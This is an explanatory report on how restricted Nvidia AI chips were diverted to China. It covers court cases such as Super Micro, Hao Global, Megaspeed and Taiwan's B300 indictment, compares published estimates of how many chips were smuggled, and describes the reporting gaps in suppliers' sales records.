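Only Sun has admitted guilt. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that he pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His plea doesn't prove the charges against the other two. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports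 that the court postponed Liaw's trial to March 2027 after a grand jury demanded documents from Super Micro.

HeadTopics' *Thai-based OBON Corp. Suspected of Smuggling Super Micro Servers to China* reports that OBON's chief executive denied any involvement, and names Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, as one of several suspected final customers. Alibaba denies receiving the servers. Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro. Fortune (2026) reported that after an internal investigation, the company fired some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies. Singapore is also investigating Super Micro over possible false declarations. Its government complained that the company had cooperated only to a limited extent, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, but Super Micro says it has been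 responsive.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The best-proven reseller case began with a sale inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu ran Hao Global, a small company near Houston that bought Nvidia chips from Lenovo's distribution center in North Carolina. The Wire China reports that Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff the chips were for an American end user. The actual buyer was a company in Shenzhen, China.

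In the first order, in October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million. If each held the usual eight chips, that was 480 chips at $22,500 each. In November, a logistics company collected the goods and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

Lenovo's record of the sale wouldn't have revealed any of this. A sale from North Carolina to Texas isn't an export, so it needed no license and produced no export filing. Hsu also acknowledged in writing that the chips had to stay in the country unless the government allowed their export, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. The export paperwork then described the chips as "Computer Servers", or in other shipments as adapter cards or adapter modules.

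Lenovo could have found out that its customer, Hao Global, had been inactive from its founding in 2014 until the month of its first order and operated from a vacant office suite. Hao Global's bank may have had even more information. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney as saying that Hsu received more than $50 million in wire transfers tied to China, some of it from a logistics company in Hong Kong. Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025, and police arrested Hsu that May.

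Hsu and Hao Global both pleaded guilty. The $160 million figure usually given for the case includes chips they only tried to buy or export. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. The court set Hsu's sentencing for February 2026.

Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, in what Covering Katy News describes as separate schemes. They accuse Gong of having workers replace Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, and Yuan of helping to recruit inspectors for the mislabeled goods and telling them to hide the destination. An undercover agent watched the relabeling at a New Jersey warehouse, and agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million the next day. Hsu's plea does not prove the charges against Gong and Yuan, which were allegations when prosecutors announced them in December 2025.

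In a similar case in Los Angeles, prosecutors charged two people in August 2025 with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips through their company, ALX Solutions. The House committee's report describes at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia, with payments from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China instead of the stated end users. Most registry proposals would record who buys a chip but not who pays for it. A field naming the payer but not the price would reveal less commercial information than an invoice and might have raised questions in both cases.

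A larger prosecution followed in 2026, when federal authorities arrested Greg Lui. Engadget reports that prosecutors accuse him of smuggling servers containing $300 million worth of AI chips to China.

### Dell servers in Shanghai

Cloud operators have a legitimate reason to buy thousands of chips, and their customers never need to see the machines. Singapore's Aperia Cloud Services was an official Nvidia cloud partner. Business Today, citing Bloomberg, reported that Aperia bought 22 Dell servers with H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia built for China. The servers later turned up at Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing.

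Dell's sales record was apparently correct but did not include the later transfer. Bloomberg found the servers listed in documents submitted to the Chinese authorities and checked their serial numbers with a person familiar with Dell's sale. This is probably the best public example of using serial numbers to match machines to a recorded sale, as a registry would need to do. However, the check required a record of the same machines in Shanghai, which Dell would not normally have, and relied on an anonymous source.

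At eight chips per server, the 22 machines contained 176 H800s. How and when they moved is unclear. The date matters because Nvidia could sell the H800 to China without a license until October 2023, when new US restrictions took effect. Dell has confirmed that it stopped all sales and support to Aperia in February 2025 over diversion concerns, but that doesn't show what route these servers took.

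Singapore police arrested Aperia's chief executive the same month. Prosecutors accuse him of defrauding server suppliers. He has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Aperia denies wrongdoing.

### Megaspeed's missing GPUs and unclear ownership

Shanghai Longteng's founder, Alice Huang, also founded Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with the unexplained gap of about 50,000 GPUs. Megaspeed declared the hardware as equipment for its own data-center business.

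Singapore's customs records could not show where the missing GPUs went, because the chips Megaspeed bought didn't enter the country. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained this to reporters, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations about server purchases and whether servers that went to Malaysia continued to another country. Malaysian authorities are investigating a Megaspeed subsidiary. To follow the chips, an investigator would need Megaspeed's purchase orders, import records from each country where it has data centers, and a count of the chips at each site.

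Megaspeed's ownership is hard to trace too. It separated from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, in 2023. Swiftdata, a Singapore company like Megaspeed, then bought it. Swiftdata's ownership is unclear, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of an investigation by C4ADS, a nonprofit research group. A registry entry listing Swiftdata as Megaspeed's parent would therefore be correct, but it wouldn't show whether Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese.

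US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025, they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list the next month, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. BIS added Megaspeed and six other entities to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's decision. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* identifies one of the six as a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denies diverting restricted chips.

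The listing is based on a risk of diversion and isn't a finding of guilt. The Justice Department has an open criminal investigation, and Megaspeed says it has complied with all applicable laws. The listing's scope is also disputed. In Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, former White House official Chris McGuire notes that BIS left out a footnote that normally extends such bans to foreign-made goods. BIS replies that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever the chips are made. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so on McGuire's reading the ban would miss most of them if BIS had no other authority over them.

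### Servers that officially stayed in Taiwan

On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people over servers that were supposed to stay in Taiwan. According to *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, an account of the prosecutors' statement in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, the case involves 130 servers with B300 chips. Of these, 74 reached mainland China, and the sellers made a profit of around $21 million on them. Early press coverage, such as IBTimes UK's *Nvidia's Most Advanced AI Servers Reached China Despite US Export Controls*, incorrectly described about 50 servers with GB300 chips, worth around $21 million.

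The chip count depends on the server model, because a B300 server normally has eight chips and a GB300 server tray has four. At eight chips each, the 74 servers would contain 592 B300s. GZERO Media values them at roughly $40 million. If that was their purchase price, the buyers in China paid about $61 million, a markup of roughly 50%.

Super Micro delivered the servers in three batches. The prosecutors' figures for what happened to them add up:

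| Batches | Servers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 66 | 16 went directly to China; 50 went through Indonesia |
| Third | 64 | 8 went through Japan and Hong Kong; Taiwanese customs stopped 56 |
| Total | 130 | 74 reached China; 56 did not |

The sale had more checks than most. Buyers needed Nvidia's approval and had to declare the end user and intended use. Orders of eight or more servers also required a site visit. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* relays a report that the buyer, a Taiwanese server trader called Flying Tiger Tech, declared it would run the servers in a data center in Taiwan. Super Micro didn't examine where Flying Tiger's money came from because a distributor, Albatron Technology, placed the order.

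The inspectors had a good chance to stop the sale in September 2025, when they reportedly found a working data center that lacked the racks, power and network capacity for 130 such servers, but nobody objected. Prosecutors allege that an Nvidia manager told headquarters the inspection was complete and hid that the money came from a mainland company. They also accuse one Super Micro employee of coaching the buyer and another of taking a share of the profits after learning where the servers were going. The records could therefore list a completed inspection without including what the inspectors had seen.

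Taiwanese customs eventually exposed the scheme when the sellers declared 56 servers for export to Japan and officials demanded a permit for strategic high-tech goods. The declaration itself contradicted the promise that the servers would stay in Taiwan, but customs could notice this only if it knew about the promise. A shared record of the end user's address would have made the conflict obvious at the first export.

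CNA's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* explains that exporting such servers to China isn't itself a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors relied mainly on charges of forgery and breach of trust. Two of the nine defendants have confessed to all the charges against them, and prosecutors want prison sentences of up to five years for the others. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* notes that Taiwan hasn't accused Nvidia of wrongdoing, and Super Micro says it isn't a target of the investigation.

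### What C4ADS found in trade and procurement records

Public records can also reveal shipments that never led to a prosecution. A September report by C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 per shipment, which is less than the price of one eight-chip H100 server.

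Some entries had no figures for weight, freight or insurance, and others had suspiciously round import values. Tom's Hardware reports that one Hong Kong importer, Profit New Limited, traded $8.7 million worth on one day in March 2025, shortly before US controls tightened. If the C4ADS total includes all of that, that day accounts for about two-thirds of the total.

These records are good evidence that chips took these routes but weaker evidence of who broke which law. Some chips went from Taiwan to Vietnam, which has testing facilities, so that part of the trip could have been legitimate. The total also includes AD102 processors, which Nvidia uses in gaming cards as well as data-center products. The records name the importer in Hong Kong rather than the organization that ended up using the chips.

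Chinese procurement records are better for identifying end users. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The institutions had bundled the chips into much larger contracts with little-known suppliers.

A contract can also leave a quantity unclear without being falsified. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a purchase by Peking University's health science center of "1 lot", which combined Nvidia networking equipment, Dell storage and a Huawei server. The buyer named the products, but the lot could contain almost any number of them.

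C4ADS argues that its figures almost certainly understate the problem because they include only chips that the documents name. That seems right, since prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants diverted goods worth 38 times as much in about three weeks as the $13.4 million that C4ADS found in three years of trade records. C4ADS also cites press reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. Tom's Hardware treats this as the value that reached China, but C4ADS describes it only as imports. Adding it to the $13.4 million would mix Megaspeed's total imports with shipments that C4ADS traced to Hong Kong and China.

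### Correct records and a Chinese parent

A company can also supply chips that end up serving Chinese customers without falsifying any record. Aivres, a server builder in California, is a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese technology group that the United States put on the Entity List in 2023. Aivres itself isn't on the list. According to Asia Times, the New York Times reported that from April 2024 to February 2026 Aivres sent Southeast Asian customers advanced technology worth at least $5.6 billion. Computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up more than $3 billion of that. Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, ultimately used the servers.

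These sales belong in a separate category because they appear to have been lawful. A US supplier doesn't export anything when it sells chips to an American subsidiary. If Aivres then shipped servers to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent, it generally needed no license before November 2026, unless it knew of a forbidden use. The export filing could correctly name Aivres as exporter, the Malaysian company as recipient and Malaysia as destination, but it would not show that Inspur owned Aivres or which companies were renting the servers.

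Megaspeed may have bought chips this way. According to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary acquired nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products, mostly from the US branch of a Chinese company under US sanctions. Aivres fits that description. If Aivres was the seller, an official would have to determine separately whether Chinese companies supplied, owned or rented Megaspeed's chips, and an ordinary invoice would help only with the first question.

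A cloud operator without a Chinese parent can raise the same problem. The House committee cites a report that ByteDance was using Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia. Even a complete record of the delivery to Malaysia would not mention ByteDance. A B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so those chips would provide more than 100 times the 12 million TPP that now triggers a license requirement.

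The November 2026 rule closes part of this gap and may also affect earlier sales. If a court accepted BIS's view that its older rules already covered data centers rented mostly to a Chinese company, some sales that looked lawful at the time might have been violations, even if their shipment records were accurate.

### False and missing fields by stage

In the table below, "missing" includes information that the law didn't require anyone to record. The legal position is as of December 2026 unless another date is given.

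| Stage and case | What the records claimed | False or missing field | What exposed it | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry: TSMC and Sophgo | Sophgo had ordered its own product | End user allegedly false | Researchers examined a Huawei processor | TSMC has faced a possible penalty; Sophgo denied dealing with Huawei |
| Server builder: Super Micro | Company-1 was using the servers in Southeast Asia | End user, location and serial number labels allegedly false | Origin of the investigation not public; cameras filmed the relabeling | One guilty plea, one trial due in March 2027, one fugitive |
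| Reseller: Hao Global | An American end user was buying the chips | End user and product description false; payer missing | Origin of the investigation not public; agents stopped a shipment in Atlanta | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty |
| Cloud operator: Aperia | Dell sold servers to a Singapore cloud company | Later transfer missing | Reporters matched serial numbers to documents in China | Chief executive pleaded not guilty |
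| Cloud operator: Megaspeed | Megaspeed imported GPUs for its own data centers | Ultimate owner unclear; location of about 50,000 GPUs unknown | Imports exceeded Nvidia's count at its sites | Entity List; criminal investigation open |
| Third-country routing: Taiwan | Flying Tiger would run the servers in Taiwan | End user and location allegedly false; source of money allegedly hidden | Customs demanded an export permit | Nine people charged in August 2026; two confessed |
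| Third-country routing: C4ADS shipments | Companies in Hong Kong and mainland China imported GPUs | End user missing; sometimes weight, freight and insurance too | C4ADS compared trade records | Research findings, not criminal charges |
| Sale through a Chinese-owned US company: Aivres | An American company exported servers to Southeast Asia | Exporter's parent and remote users missing | Reporters combined shipping, ownership and contract records | Apparently lawful |

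## How many chips have been diverted

Analysts can't count diverted chips from shipment records alone, because a smuggler's records look like ordinary sales. They start instead with indictments and press investigations, which describe chips that left lawful channels, and with advertisements from brokers in China, who can offer restricted chips fairly openly because selling them isn't illegal there. Both kinds of evidence are incomplete, so analysts also have to guess how much diversion they haven't seen.

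They give each guess a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from those ranges. Epoch AI uses the same method for chip sales. The resulting 90 percent interval leaves out the highest and lowest 5 percent of results. If one of the ranges is badly wrong, the interval will be wrong too.

### The CNAS model for 2024

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates how many chips smugglers took into China in 2024. In a 2023 paper for CNAS, Grunewald and Fist had forecast a 50 percent chance that the number would exceed 12,500. Six news outlets then reported much larger sales, including one order of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million.

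The two researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for single cards. Some sellers stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. If those averages held for every listing, the total would be

(57 × 1,200) + (75 × 400) = 98,400 chips

The paper puts the number of diverted chips at around 100,000 but describes the data as patchy and likely unreliable. Some listings are probably fake, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

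The main estimate comes from a model of two smuggling routes:

1. In the first route, shell companies buy from resellers outside China and supply vendors inside it. The model assumes 38 to 150 vendors, because The Wall Street Journal had counted about 70 and verified 25.
2. Each vendor sells between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. Multiplying vendors by sales gives the total for this route.
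3. In the second route, one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia act as fronts. Each buys 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverts 40 to 99 percent of them.
4. The model gives a 75 percent chance that smugglers used only the first route on a large scale and a 20 percent chance that they used both. The other 5 percent covers the possibility that the whole framework is wrong.

The result for 2024 is a median of about 140,000 chips, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

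The median depends heavily on how many chips each vendor sells. Roughly the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale is about 75 vendors selling 1,570 chips each, or 118,000 a year in total. But the press reports behind the model suggest an average of only about 200 chips per vendor, which the model uses as its lowest value. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell 15,000. Grunewald and Fist chose a higher range because reporters had found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. That is reasonable, but the estimate therefore depends on large deals being fairly common.

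The second route may deserve more weight in the model. In the two largest suspected cases, Megaspeed and Super Micro's customer in Bangkok, a company bought servers in bulk for its own supposed data centers. However, much of that buying was in 2025, so it is weaker evidence for 2024.

Grunewald and Fist also compare the smuggled chips with the other computing power China added in 2024, mainly Huawei chips and about a million H20s. They estimate that smuggled chips made up 1 to 40 percent of the new capacity for training, with a median of 10 percent, and 1 to 30 percent of the new capacity for inference (running finished models), with a median of 6 percent.

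The inference share is lower largely because of the H20. The paper assumes that an H20 reaches 80 percent of its rated speed in inference and an H100 only 12 percent. In training, the figures are 60 and 40 percent. Since an H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's rated computing power, its value in H100s is

Inference: 0.15 × 0.80 ÷ 0.12 = 1.0

Training: 0.15 × 0.60 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 0.22

A million H20s therefore count as a million H100s for inference but only about 220,000 for training.

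### Epoch AI's estimate from both ends

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers took chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent.

The first half of the estimate starts with a list of alleged diversions, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of these, or 89 percent. Because no court has established either quantity, the researchers assume that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, reached China. They reduce the total again for inaccurate reporting, typically by 20 percent. Finally, they divide by the detection rate, which is the share of all diversion that has become known. Their median for this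 rate is about 25 percent.

A rough calculation with middle values shows how this works. It uses 106,000 H100-equivalents for Super Micro, 55,500 for Megaspeed and 30,000 for the other cases:

(106,000 + 55,500 + 30,000) × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 613,000

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000. The rough calculation would give about 1.5 million with a detection rate of 10 percent and about 190,000 with a rate of 80 percent. Nobody has measured this rate for chips. The researchers based their guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion, which they put at 25 percent, and corporate fraud, which they put at 33 percent. They give the range as 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note.

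The second half of the estimate starts with chips for sale in China and mostly follows the CNAS method of multiplying the number of vendors by sales per vendor. For 2025, the researchers assume 20 to 200 vendors. They allow for much larger vendors between April and July, when US restrictions on the H20 pushed buyers toward the black market. They then scale up the total because they think only about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors. This gives a median of 700,000.

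The same chip can appear in both halves, since smugglers must first get it out of lawful channels and then deliver it to a buyer in China. Five sellers are on both of Epoch AI's lists of cases. The Financial Times found at least $1 billion of restricted chips on sale in China over three months in 2025, and some of them may have come from the Super Micro scheme.

Epoch AI therefore averages the two estimates instead of adding them, and gives the diversion estimate more weight. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale estimate, because both simulations produce some very high totals that pull the average up. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two estimates don't share the same errors.

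### A quarter, a third or a majority

Epoch AI gives three different figures for how important smuggling is to China. The first is that reported cases total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself. This implies that legal purchases and domestic production came to roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

The second figure, about a third, is the central estimate as a share of all China's computing power, including the smuggled chips:

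660,000 ÷ (1,200,000 + 660,000) ≈ 35 percent

Smuggled chips make up a majority only at the top of the interval, where 1.6 million out of 2.8 million would be 57 percent, and this is not Epoch AI's main finding. These figures also don't show growth from the CNAS median of 10 percent, because that share covers chips acquired in one year and adjusts for how efficiently they run.

### Comparing the estimates

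Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, extended the CNAS figure into 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives another estimate, counting H100-equivalents the same way Epoch AI does.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, in customs data for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It could also arise without smuggling, since two countries may record different origins or destinations for goods that travel through a third.

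| Estimate | Period | Unit | Median | 90 percent interval | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | Chips | About 140,000 | About 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Vendors and cloud fronts |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | Chips | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 | Average of diversion and resale |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | Chips | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 | Same |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | H100-equivalents | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 | Same |
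| Epoch AI | 2025 | H100-equivalents | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million | Same |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | H100-equivalents | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Same |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | H100-equivalents | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Projection from the CNAS figure |
| Epoch AI trade data | 2024–2025 | Dollars, Malaysian route only | More than $3 billion (not a median) | None given | Gap between customs records |

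The 140,000 and 660,000 figures can't be compared to measure growth in smuggling, because the first is a number of chips in one year and the second is an amount of computing power over two years. The CNAS and Epoch AI medians for the number of chips smuggled in 2024 are fairly close.

Epoch AI's figures suggest that smuggling grew from 2024 to 2025. Its median estimate rose by about two-thirds when measured in chips and tripled when measured in H100-equivalents. The second increase is larger because the researchers think about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the faster Blackwell generation. But the uncertainty intervals for the two years overlap widely.

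The similar results are also weaker confirmation than they seem, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI reused the CNAS ranges for vendors and sales. The customs gap is more independent, but it covers only one route.

### What US officials believe

US officials haven't published their own estimate. Engadget, summarizing Bloomberg, reported in October 2026 that operators in western China were building data centers with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, officials now think China has smuggled at least that many. That figure is below the low end of Epoch AI's interval, 211,000 chips by the end of 2025, but is consistent with it because the officials' figure is only a minimum.

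In November 2026, the Justice and Commerce Departments said prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. That total covers only the chips in those cases, and most of the charges are unproven.

The Korea Times reports that the US government approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, to Chinese buyers. Approved sales are lawful, so they don't belong in an estimate of smuggling.

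### Nvidia's denials and Huang's testimony

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times, he argued that AI servers are as tall as a wardrobe and as heavy as an elephant, so nobody could plausibly divert them from Malaysia to China.

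That describes a full rack better than the eight-chip servers in many smuggling cases. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth* compares the units on sale in China to a large suitcase. Weight is also a minor obstacle for a company with a freight forwarder. Taiwanese prosecutors say the group they charged in August 2026 used forklifts and shipping containers.

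Evidence of diversion already existed when Huang spoke. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, had described it in written testimony to the House science committee. Reporters had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. Singapore had arrested three people over $390 million of servers. Huang's statement was wrong, although none of this evidence proved how many chips had reached China.

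Chinese buyers probably still lack a good domestic alternative to Nvidia's chips, since they would otherwise have little reason to pay black-market prices. The Financial Times found sellers charging about $489,000 per unit in 2025, roughly 50 percent above the US price, and the markup in the Taiwanese case was similar. Nvidia later argued that Chinese buyers don't need to smuggle its chips because Huawei's are improving, but these markups are evidence against that.

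Huang changed his position in December 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgment. He has not said how many chips were smuggled. In a closed House interview two days earlier, he mostly said he didn't know or couldn't recall, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026).

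Huang told senators that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. But The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying that Megaspeed didn't seem to want Nvidia "to look at all the boxes", so the lack of proof may partly reflect an incomplete inspection. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having previously claimed to have counted every Megaspeed chip (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). If he made that claim, his account of the boxes contradicts it.

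Huang's reported answer about Blackwell chips is harder to believe. Infokava's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang testifies for nearly 12 hours* relays Congressman Ro Khanna's account that Huang said he knew of none in China. By then, Taiwanese prosecutors had charged an Nvidia manager in a case where 74 servers with Blackwell chips allegedly reached China.

Nvidia has a better argument when it says it can't see what happens several sales down the supply chain. Grunewald and Fist agree that chip companies often don't know where their products end up, partly because the law gives them little reason to find out. The New York Times found that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on its trade compliance team. It also found that more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips went to Megaspeed in the eight months after July 2025, although Nvidia had put the company on its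 no-sell list in June.

### Records that would narrow the range

For the known cases, the most useful records would be complete lists of serial numbers and models for the sales to Megaspeed and to Super Micro's customer in Bangkok. Investigators could compare the lists with Nvidia's inspection records and with servers found in China. The lists would also show the exact models, which would help because Epoch AI has to assume that half of the Super Micro chips were B200s. Epoch AI's assumptions give a range of about 70,000 to 252,000 H100-equivalents for the two buyers together.

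Suppliers' sales records could also help measure the detection rate, which matters more. Suppose investigators collected 200 serial numbers from smuggled servers in China, and suppliers traced 50 of them to diversion cases that were already public. That would suggest a detection rate of about 25 percent. If better evidence narrowed the rate to between 20 and 40 percent, the rough estimate above would narrow from between 190,000 and 1.5 million H100-equivalents to between 380,000 and 770,000.

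This would need records from all the main server builders, since Nvidia may not know a server's serial number. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* describes one such match, which reporters made by checking servers in Shanghai against a Dell sale in Singapore. A larger sample would have to allow for false labels, because smugglers have copied serial numbers from diverted servers onto other machines. It would also need to include privately imported servers, which may be harder to find than those on the open market.

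Grunewald and Fist have drafted a rule for future sales that would make owners report serial numbers, new owners and new locations to BIS. It would cover foreign transfers of more than 100 items in any three months, with reports due by the end of the following month. The rule would apply to the orders of 200 or 300 chips that one Chinese vendor described, but a seller transferring a few dozen at a time could stay below the threshold.

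## What companies cannot or will not report

A supplier can honestly leave a chip out of its reports because it does not know about a later sale, because it had no reason to ask, or because another company made the chip. Each gap needs a different remedy, and some currently have none.

### Sales beyond the first customer

When senators asked Jensen Huang in December 2026 how Nvidia's chips had reached China, he blamed "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times. Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to July 26, 2026 separate direct customers, such as server builders and distributors, from the indirect customers that buy through them (Nvidia, 2026). Three direct customers accounted for 44 percent of its revenue in the first half of its financial year. Nvidia deals with a few large customers, some of which sell to many buyers that Nvidia may never have contact with.

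Nvidia learns about those buyers only if its customers pass the names on, but it has considerable power to make them do so. GZERO Media reports that in November 2026 Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026) names Dell and Super Micro among those partners. If Nvidia can stop their deliveries to four countries, it can presumably also make them report each buyer's name and address, along with serial numbers.

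This power weakens with each sale. A small reseller that buys from a distributor may have no contract with Nvidia, and a company that buys used servers from another data center has none either. Only a legal duty on buyers would cover them. It would close most of the gap for honest firms, but officials would still have to look for chips held by firms that ignored it.

### Billing and delivery addresses in Singapore

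Even for a direct sale, the billing address may not show where the chips went. In the quarter to July 2025, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to a company filing quoted by Wccftech. That was about $10.3 billion. Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralize their invoices and that its products were "almost always shipped elsewhere".

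Nvidia now divides its revenue by where its direct customers have their headquarters, and it has recalculated older figures the same way.

| Direct customer's headquarters | Quarter to July 27, 2025 ($ million) | Quarter to July 26, 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 32,897 | 60,074 |
| Taiwan | 8,902 | 26,985 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 3,985 | 7,880 |
| Everywhere else | 959 | 1,282 |
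| Total | 46,743 | 96,221 |

Nvidia no longer reports Singapore on its own line. Customers in "everywhere else", which includes Singapore, accounted for less than $1 billion of revenue in the 2025 quarter. So more than $9 billion of the $10.3 billion billed to Singapore came from companies with headquarters in the United States, Taiwan or China. *NVIDIA Q2 2026*, a summary of Nvidia's earnings call, says the Singapore invoices were mainly for US customers.

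The change also had a large effect on the figures for China. For the financial year ending in January 2025, Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* gives $17.1 billion for China on the old billing basis. In *Segment Information*, a note to its later annual accounts, Nvidia puts that year's revenue from customers headquartered in China at $25.0 billion. Chinese companies therefore paid for at least $7.9 billion of products through offices in other countries.

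None of this is evidence of smuggling. The figures include gaming chips, and Lenovo, which has its headquarters in Hong Kong, sells servers worldwide. Similarly, Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of its data-center revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Nvidia warns that the end customer and shipping location may differ from the headquarters location it reports.

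Better rules could close this gap for first deliveries, because the seller or its freight forwarder has to know where to send the shipment. BIS could require sellers to report the delivery address for every sale, as it already requires the ultimate destination in some monthly reports. Customs records would help verify the addresses, though the Megaspeed case showed that Singapore's would not.

### A customer's real owners

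Suppliers can also know exactly where a customer is without knowing who controls it. Huang told senators that Nvidia was learning about companies that may have worked with Megaspeed "through media reports, just as you are", according to WKYU.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters use specialized software to search corporate filings for links to restricted companies. They rate these checks as moderately effective and classify them as a way to screen buyers before a sale rather than monitor them afterwards. A company that passes the check can still be bought by a Chinese firm a month after its servers arrive. The software also can't find owners who don't appear in public filings, such as someone who controls a company through shares held by a friend.

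Governments can sometimes do better because they can access bank records, tax returns and intelligence, but they don't always share what they find. BIS can use an "is informed" letter to formally notify a company that it needs a license to supply a particular customer. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed.

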